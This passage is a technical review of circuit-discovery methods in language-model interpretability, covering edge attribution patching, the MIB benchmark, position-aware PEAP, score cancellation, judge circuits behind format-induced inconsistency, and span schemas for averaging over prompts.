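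These results also weaken the earlier evidence for EAP, since a circuit can share most of its nodes with a hand-found one and still not do the task. Hanna and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared tasks. The circuits for naming a word's category and naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on categories.

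### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common test for these methods, with four tasks and fixed counterfactual prompts. Besides indirect objects, the tasks are arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. Instead of scoring one circuit per method, they measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them:

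f(C<sub>k</sub>) = (m(C<sub>k</sub>) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the logit difference, N the full model, ∅ the model with everything ablated and C<sub>k</sub> a circuit with a proportion k of the edges. The circuit performance ratio, ∫ f(C<sub>k</sub>) dk, is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. The circuit-model distance, ∫ |1 − f(C<sub>k</sub>)| dk, increases whether a circuit does better or worse than the model, so it is the better measure of whether a circuit reproduces the model.

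The table gives the distance for some of the methods, where lower is better. The last column shows how well each method separates true edges from the rest in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known indirect-object circuit, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder ARC questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
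|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

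Mueller and colleagues conclude that the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs is best on average over both measures. Its lead is small, and plain EAP does better on both Llama tasks shown here. Exact patching does surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts because it is slow, and they point out that it also tests each edge separately, so its scores can be wrong about what happens when many edges are removed together. The node method does poorly because choosing a node counts as choosing every edge that leaves it.

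Small circuits have little influence on these scores. The integral runs over k on a linear scale, so circuits with up to 5% of the edges cover a twentieth of the range, whereas Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1–2%. The scores also don't test positions, because the benchmark's nodes are whole components, such as an attention head.

In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues still cited this version of EAP-IG as the best on average. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, report comparable results without gradients on several small models. They score components by how closely their outputs align with the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. They look only at the last token, rather than summing over positions, and ignore indirect effects from earlier tokens. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the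 estimate. This could bring the scores closer to the true effects of patching, but a more accurate score for a whole edge still would not show at which positions the edge acts.

### Every position or none

When the search keeps an edge, it keeps that edge at every position, so the 68 edges that ACDC kept for the greater-than task correspond to 816 token-level edges on a twelve-token prompt. The attention heads also keep all their connections between positions.

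Haklay and colleagues describe two ways in which this can go wrong. With cancellation, scores of opposite sign at different positions add up to almost nothing. With overestimation, an edge with small effects at many positions outranks one with a large effect at a single position. Three invented edges show both problems:

| Edge | Scores by position | Sum | Sum of absolute scores | Largest absolute score |
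|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100 at one, −98 at another | 2 | 198 | 100 |
| B | 3 at each of ten | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| C | 20 at one | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Ranking the edges by summed score gives B, C, A. Edge A has the two strongest effects but comes last because its scores cancel, and B comes first although none of its copies has an effect above 3. Summing absolute values instead gives A, B, C. Ranking by the largest single score gives A, C, B.

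If a circuit can include only one edge, ranking by the summed score selects B. On a twelve-token prompt, B expands to ten copies with small effects and two with none. A two-edge circuit also includes C, which has one copy with an effect and eleven with none, but both copies of A remain ablated.

Whether this ranking is wrong depends on what the circuit is for. If researchers can only cut an edge everywhere or nowhere, the sum is the right quantity to estimate. Cutting A everywhere changes the output by about 2, and cutting B everywhere changes it by about 30. A circuit without A can therefore pass a component-level faithfulness test, but it explains the model poorly because it leaves out two strong effects that offset each other on this prompt but may not on the next. The objection to ranking B above C is that B needs ten token-level edges to produce an effect of 30, while C produces 20 with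 one. Researchers will only see this difference if they count the edges after expansion.

### How much the rankings change

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They scored the edges with EAP and compared the rankings from different ways of adding up the scores.

For cancellation, the first ranking summed each edge's absolute scores over all positions and prompts. The second summed the signed scores over the positions of each prompt, took the absolute value of each sum, and added these values across prompts. Scores could therefore cancel between positions in the second ranking, but not between prompts in either. For overestimation, the first ranking was compared with a third, which summed each edge's largest absolute score from each prompt.

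They then took the top 1%, 5% and 10% of each ranking and calculated the share of edges that differed. If R₁ and R₂ are two lists of length L, the difference is 1 − |R₁ ∩ R₂|/L. As a control, they applied one rule to three subsets of the data and compared the rankings in pairs, to see how much a ranking changes when only the prompts change. Control values are in brackets.

| Top edges | Cancellation: edges that differ | Cancellation: rank correlation | Overestimation: edges that differ | Overestimation: rank correlation |
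|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.1% (3.9%) | 0.760 (0.985) | 17.5% (3.6%) | 0.772 (0.984) |
| 5% | 13.4% (2.4%) | 0.831 (0.991) | 14.6% (2.1%) | 0.811 (0.993) |
| 10% | 12.1% (2.3%) | 0.877 (0.992) | 12.4% (2.2%) | 0.864 (0.993) |

The top 1% of GPT-2 small's edges is about 325 edges. Allowing cancellation replaces about 56 of them, compared with about 13 in the control. All the differences from the controls are statistically significant, and they are largest among the highest-ranked edges, which are the most likely to end up in a circuit.

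Haklay and colleagues compared rankings with each other and not with a known true circuit, so the percentages are not error rates. The sum of absolute scores serves as the ranking free of cancellation in the first comparison and as the ranking that overestimates in the second. The largest-score rule is not obviously correct either, because it gives an edge no credit for contributing at several positions. All the rankings also contain the errors of EAP's first-order estimates. The measurement shows that the choice of rule changes the list of edges far more than the choice of prompts does, at least for this model and task. Determining which list makes the better circuit requires a faithfulness test.

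### Cancellation between prompts

A year earlier, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) examined cancellation between prompts. It scored nodes rather than edges and gave every component a separate node at each token position, so scores did not cancel between positions. It defined a node's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect, but estimated it by taking the absolute value for each pair of prompts and then averaging.

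The two orders give different results for a node that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half. Its average effect is near zero, but its estimated importance is high. Kramár and colleagues accept such false positives because they find them when they then patch the top-ranked nodes one by one, whereas a node wrongly ranked near the bottom would never be patched.

They measure the problem with a cancellation ratio,

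1 − |Σ I| / Σ |I|,

where I is the node's effect on one pair of prompts. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Applied to positions instead of prompts, it would be 1 − 2/198, or 0.99, for edge A. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation happened frequently on indirect-object prompts in models of several sizes, but they left open how many important nodes it would cause a search to miss.

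They also found that a node's effects can cancel within a single prompt. A node can affect the output directly and through later layers, and these effects can oppose each other. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1, but a gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives an estimate of 0.1. AtP*, their improved method, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It also recalculates the attention weights exactly when patching queries and keys, because the gradient approximates the effect of patching poorly when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token. The blocking helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since the cancellation tends to affect different nodes on different prompts.

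### One circuit for many prompts

Edge scores are averaged over prompts as well as summed over positions, so an edge in the final circuit is active on every prompt, even if its score came from only a few.

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding, which asks which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the separate EAP-IG circuits did not transfer between the tasks. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from an equal mixture, also with 5% of the model's edges, reached 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. High faithfulness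 therefore does not show that the model handles all the prompts in the same way.

Something similar can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks and checked whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Of the 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. Position mattered in some of the failures. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts asking about the eighth. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts with similar edge scores before averaging, and finding a circuit for each group.

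*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for a circuit that explains the model's answer to a single prompt, without averaging scores over a dataset. With 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits for single prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, even though each had to fit only one prompt. One circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's overall performance. Wu and Barez attribute the weaker single-prompt results to noise in the gradients and to the scores ignoring interactions between edges. Averaging over a dataset lowers the scores of edges that score highly on one prompt by chance. The two figures are not fully comparable, because errors on different prompts can offset each other in the dataset figure.

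Harder questions made the problem worse. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct before it did better than a random choice of edges. The usual faithfulness score also became unreliable. On one marketing question, the model's margin for the right answer was −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the counterfactual one, while a circuit's margin was 0.10. The circuit had moved further from the model than the counterfactual prompt had, but because the two baselines were so close, it scored 215%. Wu and Barez replace this score with

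1 − min(|L(M(q)) − L(C(q))| / |L(M(q)) − L(M(q′))|, 1),

where L is the margin, M the model, C the circuit, q the prompt and q′ its counterfactual. The new score penalises overshooting as much as undershooting and stays between 0 and 1. The marketing circuit gets 0.

They also noticed that when EAP-IG failed on a prompt, it could succeed on a paraphrase, and the circuit from the paraphrase then worked on the original. Their method, Best-of-N sampling, uses this to find circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges that recover, on average, about 60% of its performance on an MMLU question. Picking the best of several candidates will raise the score somewhat in any case, but the result suggests that the earlier failures came from the search and not from a lack of small circuits. The method still merges token positions, which is why a paraphrase's circuit can run on the original even when the two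 prompts have different numbers of tokens.

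## Scoring edges between token positions

Haklay and colleagues' position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each token-level copy of an edge separately instead of summing the scores over positions. This is a simple change, since Syed and colleagues' EAP already computes a score for each position before adding them up. Unlike EAP, PEAP also scores the connections by which attention carries information from one token to another, which requires a new calculation.

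### Why the ordinary score stays within one position

EAP multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at another component's input. Both vectors come from the same token position, because a component reads the residual stream only at its own position. The formula has no term for the step inside an attention head that combines a query from one position with keys and values from others.

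In the fourteen-token sentence about Mary and John, name mover 9.9 reads "Mary" at token 2 and writes at token 14. EAP can score the edge from the token embedding to the head's value input at token 2. But the gradient at that input combines the effects of every later position where the head uses the value, so the score doesn't show where the information goes. In hand-drawn circuits, researchers usually inferred the destination from attention patterns. Haklay and colleagues object that this method doesn't scale, that it leaves room for human bias, and that a high attention weight may not mean the connection affects the answer.

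The token-level graph fills this gap with query, key and value edges between copies of the same head, running from position t′ to the same or a later position t. The simplest route from "Mary" to the logits through head 9.9 then has three edges: one from the embedding to the head at token 2, a value edge from there to the same head at token 14, and one from there to the logits.

A twelve-token prompt has 78 such pairs of positions, so the 144 heads of GPT-2 small contribute 144 × 78 × 3 = 33,696 attention edges. Twelve copies of the 32,491 ordinary edges bring the total to about 424,000. Attention edges make up 8% of this graph, but their share grows with prompt length, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the length.

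### The query, key and value edges

The output of a head at position t is

z<sub>t</sub> = W<sub>O</sub> softmax(q<sub>t</sub>K<sub>t</sub>ᵀ / √d<sub>k</sub>) V<sub>t</sub>.

Here q<sub>t</sub> is the query at position t, K<sub>t</sub> and V<sub>t</sub> hold the keys and values from positions 1 to t, and d<sub>k</sub> is the dimension of a key vector. The softmax turns the match between the query and each key into attention weights that sum to 1. The matrix W<sub>O</sub> converts the weighted sum of values into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

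PEAP scores an attention edge in three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean and counterfactual prompts, and store the queries, keys and values from both runs.
2. Replace one vector in the formula with its counterfactual version, and recompute the head's output to get z*<sub>t</sub>.
3. Multiply the change in the output by the gradient of the metric at that output: (z*<sub>t</sub> − z<sub>t</sub>)ᵀ ∇<sub>z<sub>t</sub></sub>M(x).

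For a value edge, step 2 replaces the value at t′ and keeps the attention weights unchanged. For a key edge, it replaces the key at t′, which changes how well that position matches the query. Because the weights must add up to 1, the weights on the other positions change too. For a query edge, step 2 uses the counterfactual query only for the match with the key at t′ and keeps the clean query for the other keys. Using two queries lets PEAP assign part of the query's effect to one pair of positions, although the model itself compares a single query with every key.

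Suppose a head at position 3 gives positions 1, 2 and 3 attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. For simplicity, let the values at those positions be scalars, 10, 2 and 2, with W<sub>O</sub> already applied, and let each unit of output add 0.5 to the logit difference. The clean output is 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.4. The table shows the three edges from position 1 to position 3.

| Edge | What changes | New output | Change | Score |
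|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The first value falls from 10 to 5 | 4.4 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| Key | The attention ratio becomes 2:1:1 | 6.0 | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| Query | The attention ratio becomes 3:1:1 | 6.8 | −1.6 | −0.8 |

The value score includes the attention weight as a factor, but it also depends on how much the value differs between the two prompts and whether the head's output affects the metric. A head can therefore attend strongly to a token and still get a score of zero. This addresses the objection to inferring connections from attention patterns.

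Step 2 is exact, so PEAP doesn't approximate the softmax with a gradient. Kramár and colleagues recalculated attention weights for the same reason in AtP*. Everything after the head's output is still a first-order estimate from the clean run, so PEAP can miss an edge if the metric is flat there, just as EAP can. The scores also ignore interactions. Replacing both the key and the value in the example would lower the output to 3.5 and reduce the logit difference by 2.45, but the two separate scores add up to −3.2.

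### Building the circuit backwards

The highest-scoring edges may not connect with each other, since an edge can lead into a component with no outgoing edge in the circuit or leave one with no incoming edge. Haklay and colleagues therefore adapt Hanna and colleagues' greedy method, which works backwards by repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit. They start from the logits at the last token. An attention edge can add a node at an earlier token, so the circuit spreads back through the sentence as well as the layers. After N steps, the algorithm removes every node that has no path from a token embedding, along with its edges.

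A small invented graph shows how this works. Components A and B both read the embedding and write to the logits.

| Edge | Absolute score |
|---|---|
| A to logits | 3 |
| Embedding to A | 2 |
| B to logits | 1 |
| Embedding to B | 9 |

With N = 2, the algorithm adds the edge from A to the logits and then the edge from the embedding to A. Their scores total 5, while the scores of the two edges through B total 10. The algorithm misses the edge from the embedding to B, which scores 9, because that edge only becomes available after the edge from B to the logits, which scores 1, has been added. With N = 3, the algorithm also adds the edge from B to the logits, but B has no input, so the final step removes that edge and leaves two. With N = 4, all the edges stay.

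N is therefore an upper limit on the size of the circuit, which can exclude a strong early edge because a weak edge lies between it and the logits. The construction guarantees that every remaining node lies on a path from the input to the output, but checking whether those paths carry enough information to do the task requires running the circuit.

### The Greater-Than test

Haklay and colleagues first compared PEAP with position-free EAP on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. After a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the model should give a number above 41. All the prompts share one template and have twelve tokens, with the last two digits of the starting year always at token 8, so the researchers can average scores across prompts at each position.

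The counterfactual prompt changes the starting year to one ending in "01", which makes almost any completion valid. The metric M is the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones. Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find the circuits and another 500 to evaluate them, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. GPT-2 small had an accuracy of 100% on this task. Llama-3-8B's accuracy was zero, so they left it out of this test. It apparently failed because its tokenizer splits a year into three digits and one digit, which makes a prompt that stops after two digits unfamiliar.

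They measured faithfulness in two ways:

- Soft faithfulness: F<sub>S</sub>(C) = M(C) / M(𝓜), the circuit's metric divided by the full model's.
- Hard faithfulness: F<sub>H</sub>(C) = 1{C<sub>T</sub> = 𝓜<sub>T</sub>}, which is 1 if the circuit C and the model 𝓜 predict the same token at the last position T, and 0 if they don't. The average over prompts is the proportion on which they agree.

Suppose the model gives valid years a probability of 0.90 and invalid years 0.05, and its first choice is "45". A circuit that matches both probabilities but has "50" as its first choice gets a soft score of 1 and a hard score of 0. If another circuit's metric is 0.34 but its first choice is "45", it gets a soft score of 0.4 and a hard score of 1.

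Haklay and colleagues consider the hard score more closely tied to behaviour. It is strict on this task, because 58 completions are valid after "41" and the circuit's top completion has to match the model's. But it leaves out the probabilities of all lower-ranked completions. Unlike Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, neither score subtracts the result for a fully ablated model, so an empty circuit doesn't necessarily score zero.

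The faithfulness curves cover circuits of roughly 32 to 131,000 edges (2<sup>5</sup> to 2<sup>17</sup>). The upper end is almost a third of the graph. Haklay and colleagues report that PEAP's circuits need "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges" than position-free ones to reach similar faithfulness, but they don't give the size of any particular circuit.

Part of this advantage comes from how edges are counted, because each ordinary edge of a position-free circuit counts twelve times on these prompts. If attention edges are counted the same way, including one head adds 234 edges, even if the head only needs to carry the starting year from token 8 to token 12. PEAP can include just the edges between those two tokens. It can also include edges whose scores would cancel in a sum, so some of the gain may come from a better ranking, but the curves don't separate the two effects.

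The experiment shows that a much shorter list of token-level edges can reproduce the model's predictions on new prompts from the same template. It doesn't test whether the list is minimal or complete.

### Circuits for judging text

Researchers often use language models to grade text, but a model's verdict can change with the answer format. Gemma-3-12B, for example, gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity score of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used PEAP to look for the cause. They hypothesized that one part of the model forms a judgement and other parts convert it into a number or a word.

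The experiments used five instruction-tuned models: Gemma-3 (12B and 27B), Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B), and Llama-3.1 (8B). Each model gave ratings from 1 to 5 on five tasks. For each task, the researchers paired texts that deserved opposite ratings.

| Dataset | What the model rates | The two texts in a pair | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Grammar of a sentence | Acceptable and unacceptable | 145 |
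| MultiNLI | Whether a hypothesis is consistent with a premise | Entailed and contradicted | Up to 500 |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | Similarity of at least 4 and at most 2 | 189 |
| RewardBench | Helpfulness of a response | Preferred and rejected | 150–200 |
| Yelp | Positivity of a review | Five stars and one star | 145–200 |

Both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens because PEAP subtracts their activations position by position. But tokens at the same position don't necessarily correspond. In a pair of Yelp reviews, the fifth word of one may have nothing to do with the fifth word of the other, so the score at that position reflects every difference between them. Scores are easier to interpret near the end of the prompt, where the instruction is identical. To combine pairs of different lengths, Feldhus and colleagues count positions from the end, which aligns the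 instructions but not the texts.

The metric is the expected rating, EV = Σ<sub>r</sub> r · P(r), where P(r) is the probability of rating r. The scores estimate how much the expected rating would change if one edge in the corrupted run (the run on the counterfactual prompt) got back its clean value. For an edge from sender S to receiver R at one position, and for an edge from the value at position i to the head's output at position j, they are

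m (S<sub>clean</sub> − S<sub>corr</sub>) · ∇R and m A<sub>j,i</sub> (V<sub>i,clean</sub> − V<sub>i,corr</sub>) · ∇Z<sub>j</sub>.

A<sub>j,i</sub> is the attention weight, and the gradients come from the corrupted run. The second formula covers only value edges, so in the earlier example it would score the first row of the table but not the key and query edges. These circuits can therefore show which tokens a head takes information from, but not what made the head attend to them.

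The factor m corrects for opposite signs. In half of the pairs the clean prompt should get the higher rating, and in the other half the corrupted prompt should. Suppose restoring an edge raises the rating by 0.4 in a pair of the first kind and lowers it by 0.4 in a pair of the second. Both changes move the rating towards its clean value, but the two scores add up to zero. Feldhus and colleagues set m to the sign of EV<sub>clean</sub> − EV<sub>corr</sub>, which makes both scores +0.4. This removes the cancellation caused by their own design, but an edge's scores still cancel if it moves one pair towards the clean rating and another away from it.

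### How much of the rating the top edges recover

To test a circuit, Feldhus and colleagues start from the corrupted run and restore the k edges with the largest absolute scores to their clean values, each at its own token position. For one pair, the recovery is

(EV(C<sub>k</sub>) − EV<sub>corr</sub>) / (EV<sub>clean</sub> − EV<sub>corr</sub>).

If the clean rating is 4.6, the corrupted rating is 1.6 and the restored edges raise the rating to 4.0, the recovery is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8. To limit the effect of near-zero denominators, they skip pairs in which the two ratings differ by less than 0.05 and report the median. As a check, they divide the total recovery over all pairs by the total gap. On MultiNLI, this gives a recovery of 1.10 for Gemma-3-12B with only five edges, which they attribute to the few pairs with large gaps.

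In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in ratings, while restoring random edges recovered almost none. In Gemma-3-12B, median recovery reached 0.96 on MultiNLI with 25 edges, 1.00 on STS-B with 50 and 0.95 on CoLA with 100. This model's CoLA graph has about 1.46 million candidate edges, so 200 edges are less than 0.02% of them. In Gemma-3-27B, five edges were enough to reach 1.02 on RewardBench.

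This test is easier to pass than the Greater-Than test, in which information must travel from the embeddings to the logits through the circuit. Here, each restored edge gets its clean value from a run of the full model. The researchers also take the top edges from the ranking without building a connected circuit backwards from the logits. A few edges near the output can therefore pass on a judgement that the rest of the model has already computed. That probably explains the five-edge result, since Feldhus and colleagues say the computation for this task is concentrated in a few edges in deep layers. High recovery shows that the selected edges carry enough information to change the rating, but the circuit may omit the steps that produced that information.

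The four exceptions show different recovery patterns. In Gemma-3-12B, recovery stayed near zero on RewardBench and Yelp, even with 200 edges. In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery rose slowly on MultiNLI, while on Yelp it peaked at about 0.40 and then fell as more edges were restored, which suggests that some of the later edges counteracted the earlier ones.

Unstable scores don't fully account for the two Gemma failures. Feldhus and colleagues split the pairs in half, traced a circuit from each half, and measured the overlap between the top 100 edges (shared edges divided by all edges in either list). The overlap was 25.6% on RewardBench and 22.4% on Yelp, much lower than on MultiNLI (64.8%) or STS-B (77.2%) but well above that of random lists (less than 7%). A ranking can therefore be partly reproducible even when its top edges aren't enough to restore the behaviour.

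Feldhus and colleagues think the failures occurred because judging and factual knowledge are entangled in Gemma-3-12B. Their evidence comes from ablating a shared circuit found on CoLA, MultiNLI and STS-B, so it doesn't directly explain what happened on the other two tasks. The circuits for those tasks may need more than 200 edges, or the scores may have ranked the wrong edges highest.

### LRPEAP and the choice of gradient

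PEAP's ranking depends on the gradient, so Feldhus and colleagues repeated the tracing on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B with a variant, LRPEAP. It keeps the same edges and positions but replaces the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses special rules to pass credit back through operations such as normalisation.

The top 200 edges from the two methods had a mean overlap of 0.43 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.41 in Gemma-3-12B, far above the chance levels of 0.03 and 0.06. For two lists of 200 edges, an overlap of 0.42 means that they share about 118. Recovery was similar in most cases, but in five, the other method's recovery peaked at 100 edges or fewer and had fallen below PEAP's by 200 edges. The researchers trace this drop to lower-ranked edges with the wrong sign.

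ACDC, which tests edges by running the model, agreed much less with either method. ACDC is slow, so the comparison of all three methods used only ten MultiNLI pairs. PEAP and LRPEAP had an edge overlap of 0.31 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-12B, while PEAP and ACDC had only 0.03 and 0.02. The overlaps with ACDC are still several times higher than chance. In Gemma-3-12B, the component overlaps were closer to each other, at 0.37 for PEAP and LRPEAP and 0.31 for PEAP and ACDC. With only ten pairs, it is hard to say which list is better. The agreement between PEAP and LRPEAP may come partly from their shared scoring formula, so it is weak evidence that they found the only circuit for the task.

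### Back to whole components

To compare tasks in the study's later experiments, Feldhus and colleagues rank the edges with their positions, then reduce each edge to a sender and a receiver, which drops much of the detail that PEAP provides. This is understandable, because a position in a restaurant review has no counterpart in a grammar question. But it means an edge counts as shared even if it acts on the text in one task and on the instruction in another.

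By this measure, the top-200 circuits for CoLA and MultiNLI in Gemma-3-12B had a component overlap of 61.0%, and those for CoLA and RewardBench had 48.8%. Edge overlap between pairs of tasks was lower, at 16–42%. The tasks therefore use many of the same components, though those components may do different things in each task.

The researchers use the same kind of comparison to separate judging from formatting. For each dataset, they traced one circuit for ratings and another for classification answers such as "Yes" or "No". They call the shared part the Latent Evaluator and the rest the Task Formatters. For CoLA in Gemma-3-12B, three of the seventeen attention heads they analysed were shared, nine were specific to ratings and five were specific to classification.

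They also plotted the PEAP scores of individual heads by position. One of the shared heads, L46H12 (head 12 in layer 46), carries information from the end of the instruction to the "Rating" token. On STS-B, the shared heads included L20H9, which seems to compare the two sentences. On CoLA, L20H9 appears only in the rating circuit, where it moves information from the sentence into the instruction. The same head therefore belongs to the evaluator on one task and to a formatter on another. A comparison without positions wouldn't show whether its role had changed or whether it had just fallen below the cutoff in one circuit.

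When Feldhus and colleagues reworded the instruction, the circuits changed about as much as they did between two halves of the data. Renaming labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" reduced the overlap by a further 10–25 percentage points, so part of each circuit seems to depend on the labels rather than on the judgement.

The next experiment tested whether the evaluator is specific to judging. For each model, the researchers merged the evaluators from CoLA, MultiNLI and STS-B and zeroed the output of every component that sent at least one selected edge. This ablation counterpart to source-level evaluation removes a component's output at all tokens and for all receivers, even if the edge was selected at only one token and for one receiver. The control zeroes the same number of randomly chosen heads and MLP blocks from outside the evaluator. The table gives accuracy on clinical knowledge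 questions from MMLU.

| Model | Components zeroed | Before | Evaluator zeroed | Random components zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLP blocks | 78% | 48% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLP blocks | 76% | 47% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLP blocks | 79% | 18% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLP blocks | 88% | 85% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLP blocks | 79% | 82% | 80.0% |

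Feldhus and colleagues call the evaluator modular if zeroing it does no more damage to knowledge than the random control. Every model except Gemma-3-12B passes. But this is a very weak test for the two smallest models, because the control itself reduces them to roughly the level of guessing on four-option questions. The evaluator can therefore pass even though removing it lowers accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

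The control also isn't matched for depth. The evaluators are mostly in the middle and later layers, while a random choice can include the earliest MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that the first MLP block was the only one whose removal did serious harm by itself. Removing an early block may have had a similar effect in Qwen2.5-14B, where the control's standard deviation was 31.2 percentage points over three trials.

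To test judging, the researchers replaced the evaluator's edges one after another with values from the corrupted prompt, and the ratings eventually collapsed on every task they tested. For the knowledge questions, they instead set whole components to zero. The corrupted prompt deserves the opposite rating, so its values add a competing judgement as well as removing the original one. The difference between the two results could therefore come from the type of ablation as well as from what the evaluator does. Applying the same ablation to both would make the comparison fairer.

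A narrower result from Gemma-3-12B is more convincing. Zeroing only the three shared heads lowered accuracy by 14–18 percentage points on all three MMLU subjects tested, while zeroing three random heads had no effect, so those heads are not specific to judging text in this model.

Finally, Feldhus and colleagues copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt with a high rating into a classification prompt that the model would otherwise answer negatively. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to positive in at least 99% of pairs on MultiNLI, STS-B and RewardBench. The evaluator's components in this model therefore carry enough information to change the verdict in another format. The effect was much weaker in the other models. The answer changed in more than half of the pairs in only seven of the 24 combinations tested, and five of those were in Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma-3-27B, the rate was 96.8%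 on STS-B but 0.7% on MultiNLI.

The researchers mostly blame the formatters, which they think fail to convert a sound judgement into the right word. But they acknowledge that the evaluator's activations may also depend on the format, and another of their experiments leaves this possibility open. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding a direction taken from CoLA ratings raised the average MultiNLI rating from 2.75 to 4.94, but adding a direction taken from yes-or-no answers on STS-B lowered the average rating on STS-B from 2.86 to 2.08. A format-independent judgement should have transferred in both cases, unless the formatter interfered. Testing this would require following the signal from the evaluator to the formatter along particular edges and positions, which copying whole components doesn't do.

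## Circuits over labelled spans and their expansion to each prompt

PEAP gives every token-level edge its own score on a single prompt. To find a circuit for a whole dataset, researchers have to average these scores over many prompts, which only works if a position number means the same thing on each of them. It does in the Greater-Than data, where all prompts share one template. The indirect-object prompts come from fifteen templates, and their positions don't line up. Haklay and colleagues give these two examples:

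- "Then, Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to"
- "Then, Jessica and Elizabeth went to the office. Jessica gave a drink to"

Both prompts have fifteen tokens, counting punctuation, but the second mention of the subject (S2) is token 13 in the first and token 11 in the second. Averaging at position 11 would mix edges at "and" with edges at "Jessica", and it would split the scores of the induction heads, which act at S2, between two positions. When prompts differ in length, the last token's position also varies, and the longer prompts have positions that the shorter ones lack. Counting from the end, as Feldhus and colleagues did, aligns the last token but not the tokens before the point where the prompts diverge.

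Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling five single-token roles by hand (IO, S1, S1+1, S2 and End), which was enough because the heads in their circuit act only at those tokens. But an automated search scores edges at every token, so every token needs a label.

### Schemas and the abstract graph

Haklay and colleagues label the tokens with a schema, an ordered list of spans that applies to every prompt in the dataset. A span is a run of consecutive tokens with one role, and the spans together cover the whole prompt. For the indirect-object task, they extended the five roles to this schema:

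| Span | Tokens in the example | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | When | 1 |
| IO | Mary | 2 |
| and | and | 3 |
| S1 | John | 4 |
| S1+1 | went | 5 |
| action1 | to the store, | 6–9 |
| S2 | John | 10 |
| action2 | gave a drink | 11–13 |
| to | to | 14 |

The schema defines an abstract graph with the same structure as the model's graph on an input with one token per span. With nine spans, GPT-2 small's abstract graph has 311,859 edges, compared with 500,234 in the token-level graph for the fourteen-token example. The abstract graph is the same for every prompt, so its edges can serve as common units for the average.

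Three formulas connect the two graphs. Let e be an abstract edge from component u at span s₁ to component v at span s₂. On prompt x, it stands for the set

f<sub>x</sub>(e) = {(u<sub>i</sub>, v<sub>j</sub>) ∈ E<sub>x</sub> : i ∈ s₁, j ∈ s₂},

where E<sub>x</sub> contains the token-level edges of that prompt. These are all the real edges of the same kind that start in the first span and end in the second. The score of e is the sum over this set, averaged over the dataset D:

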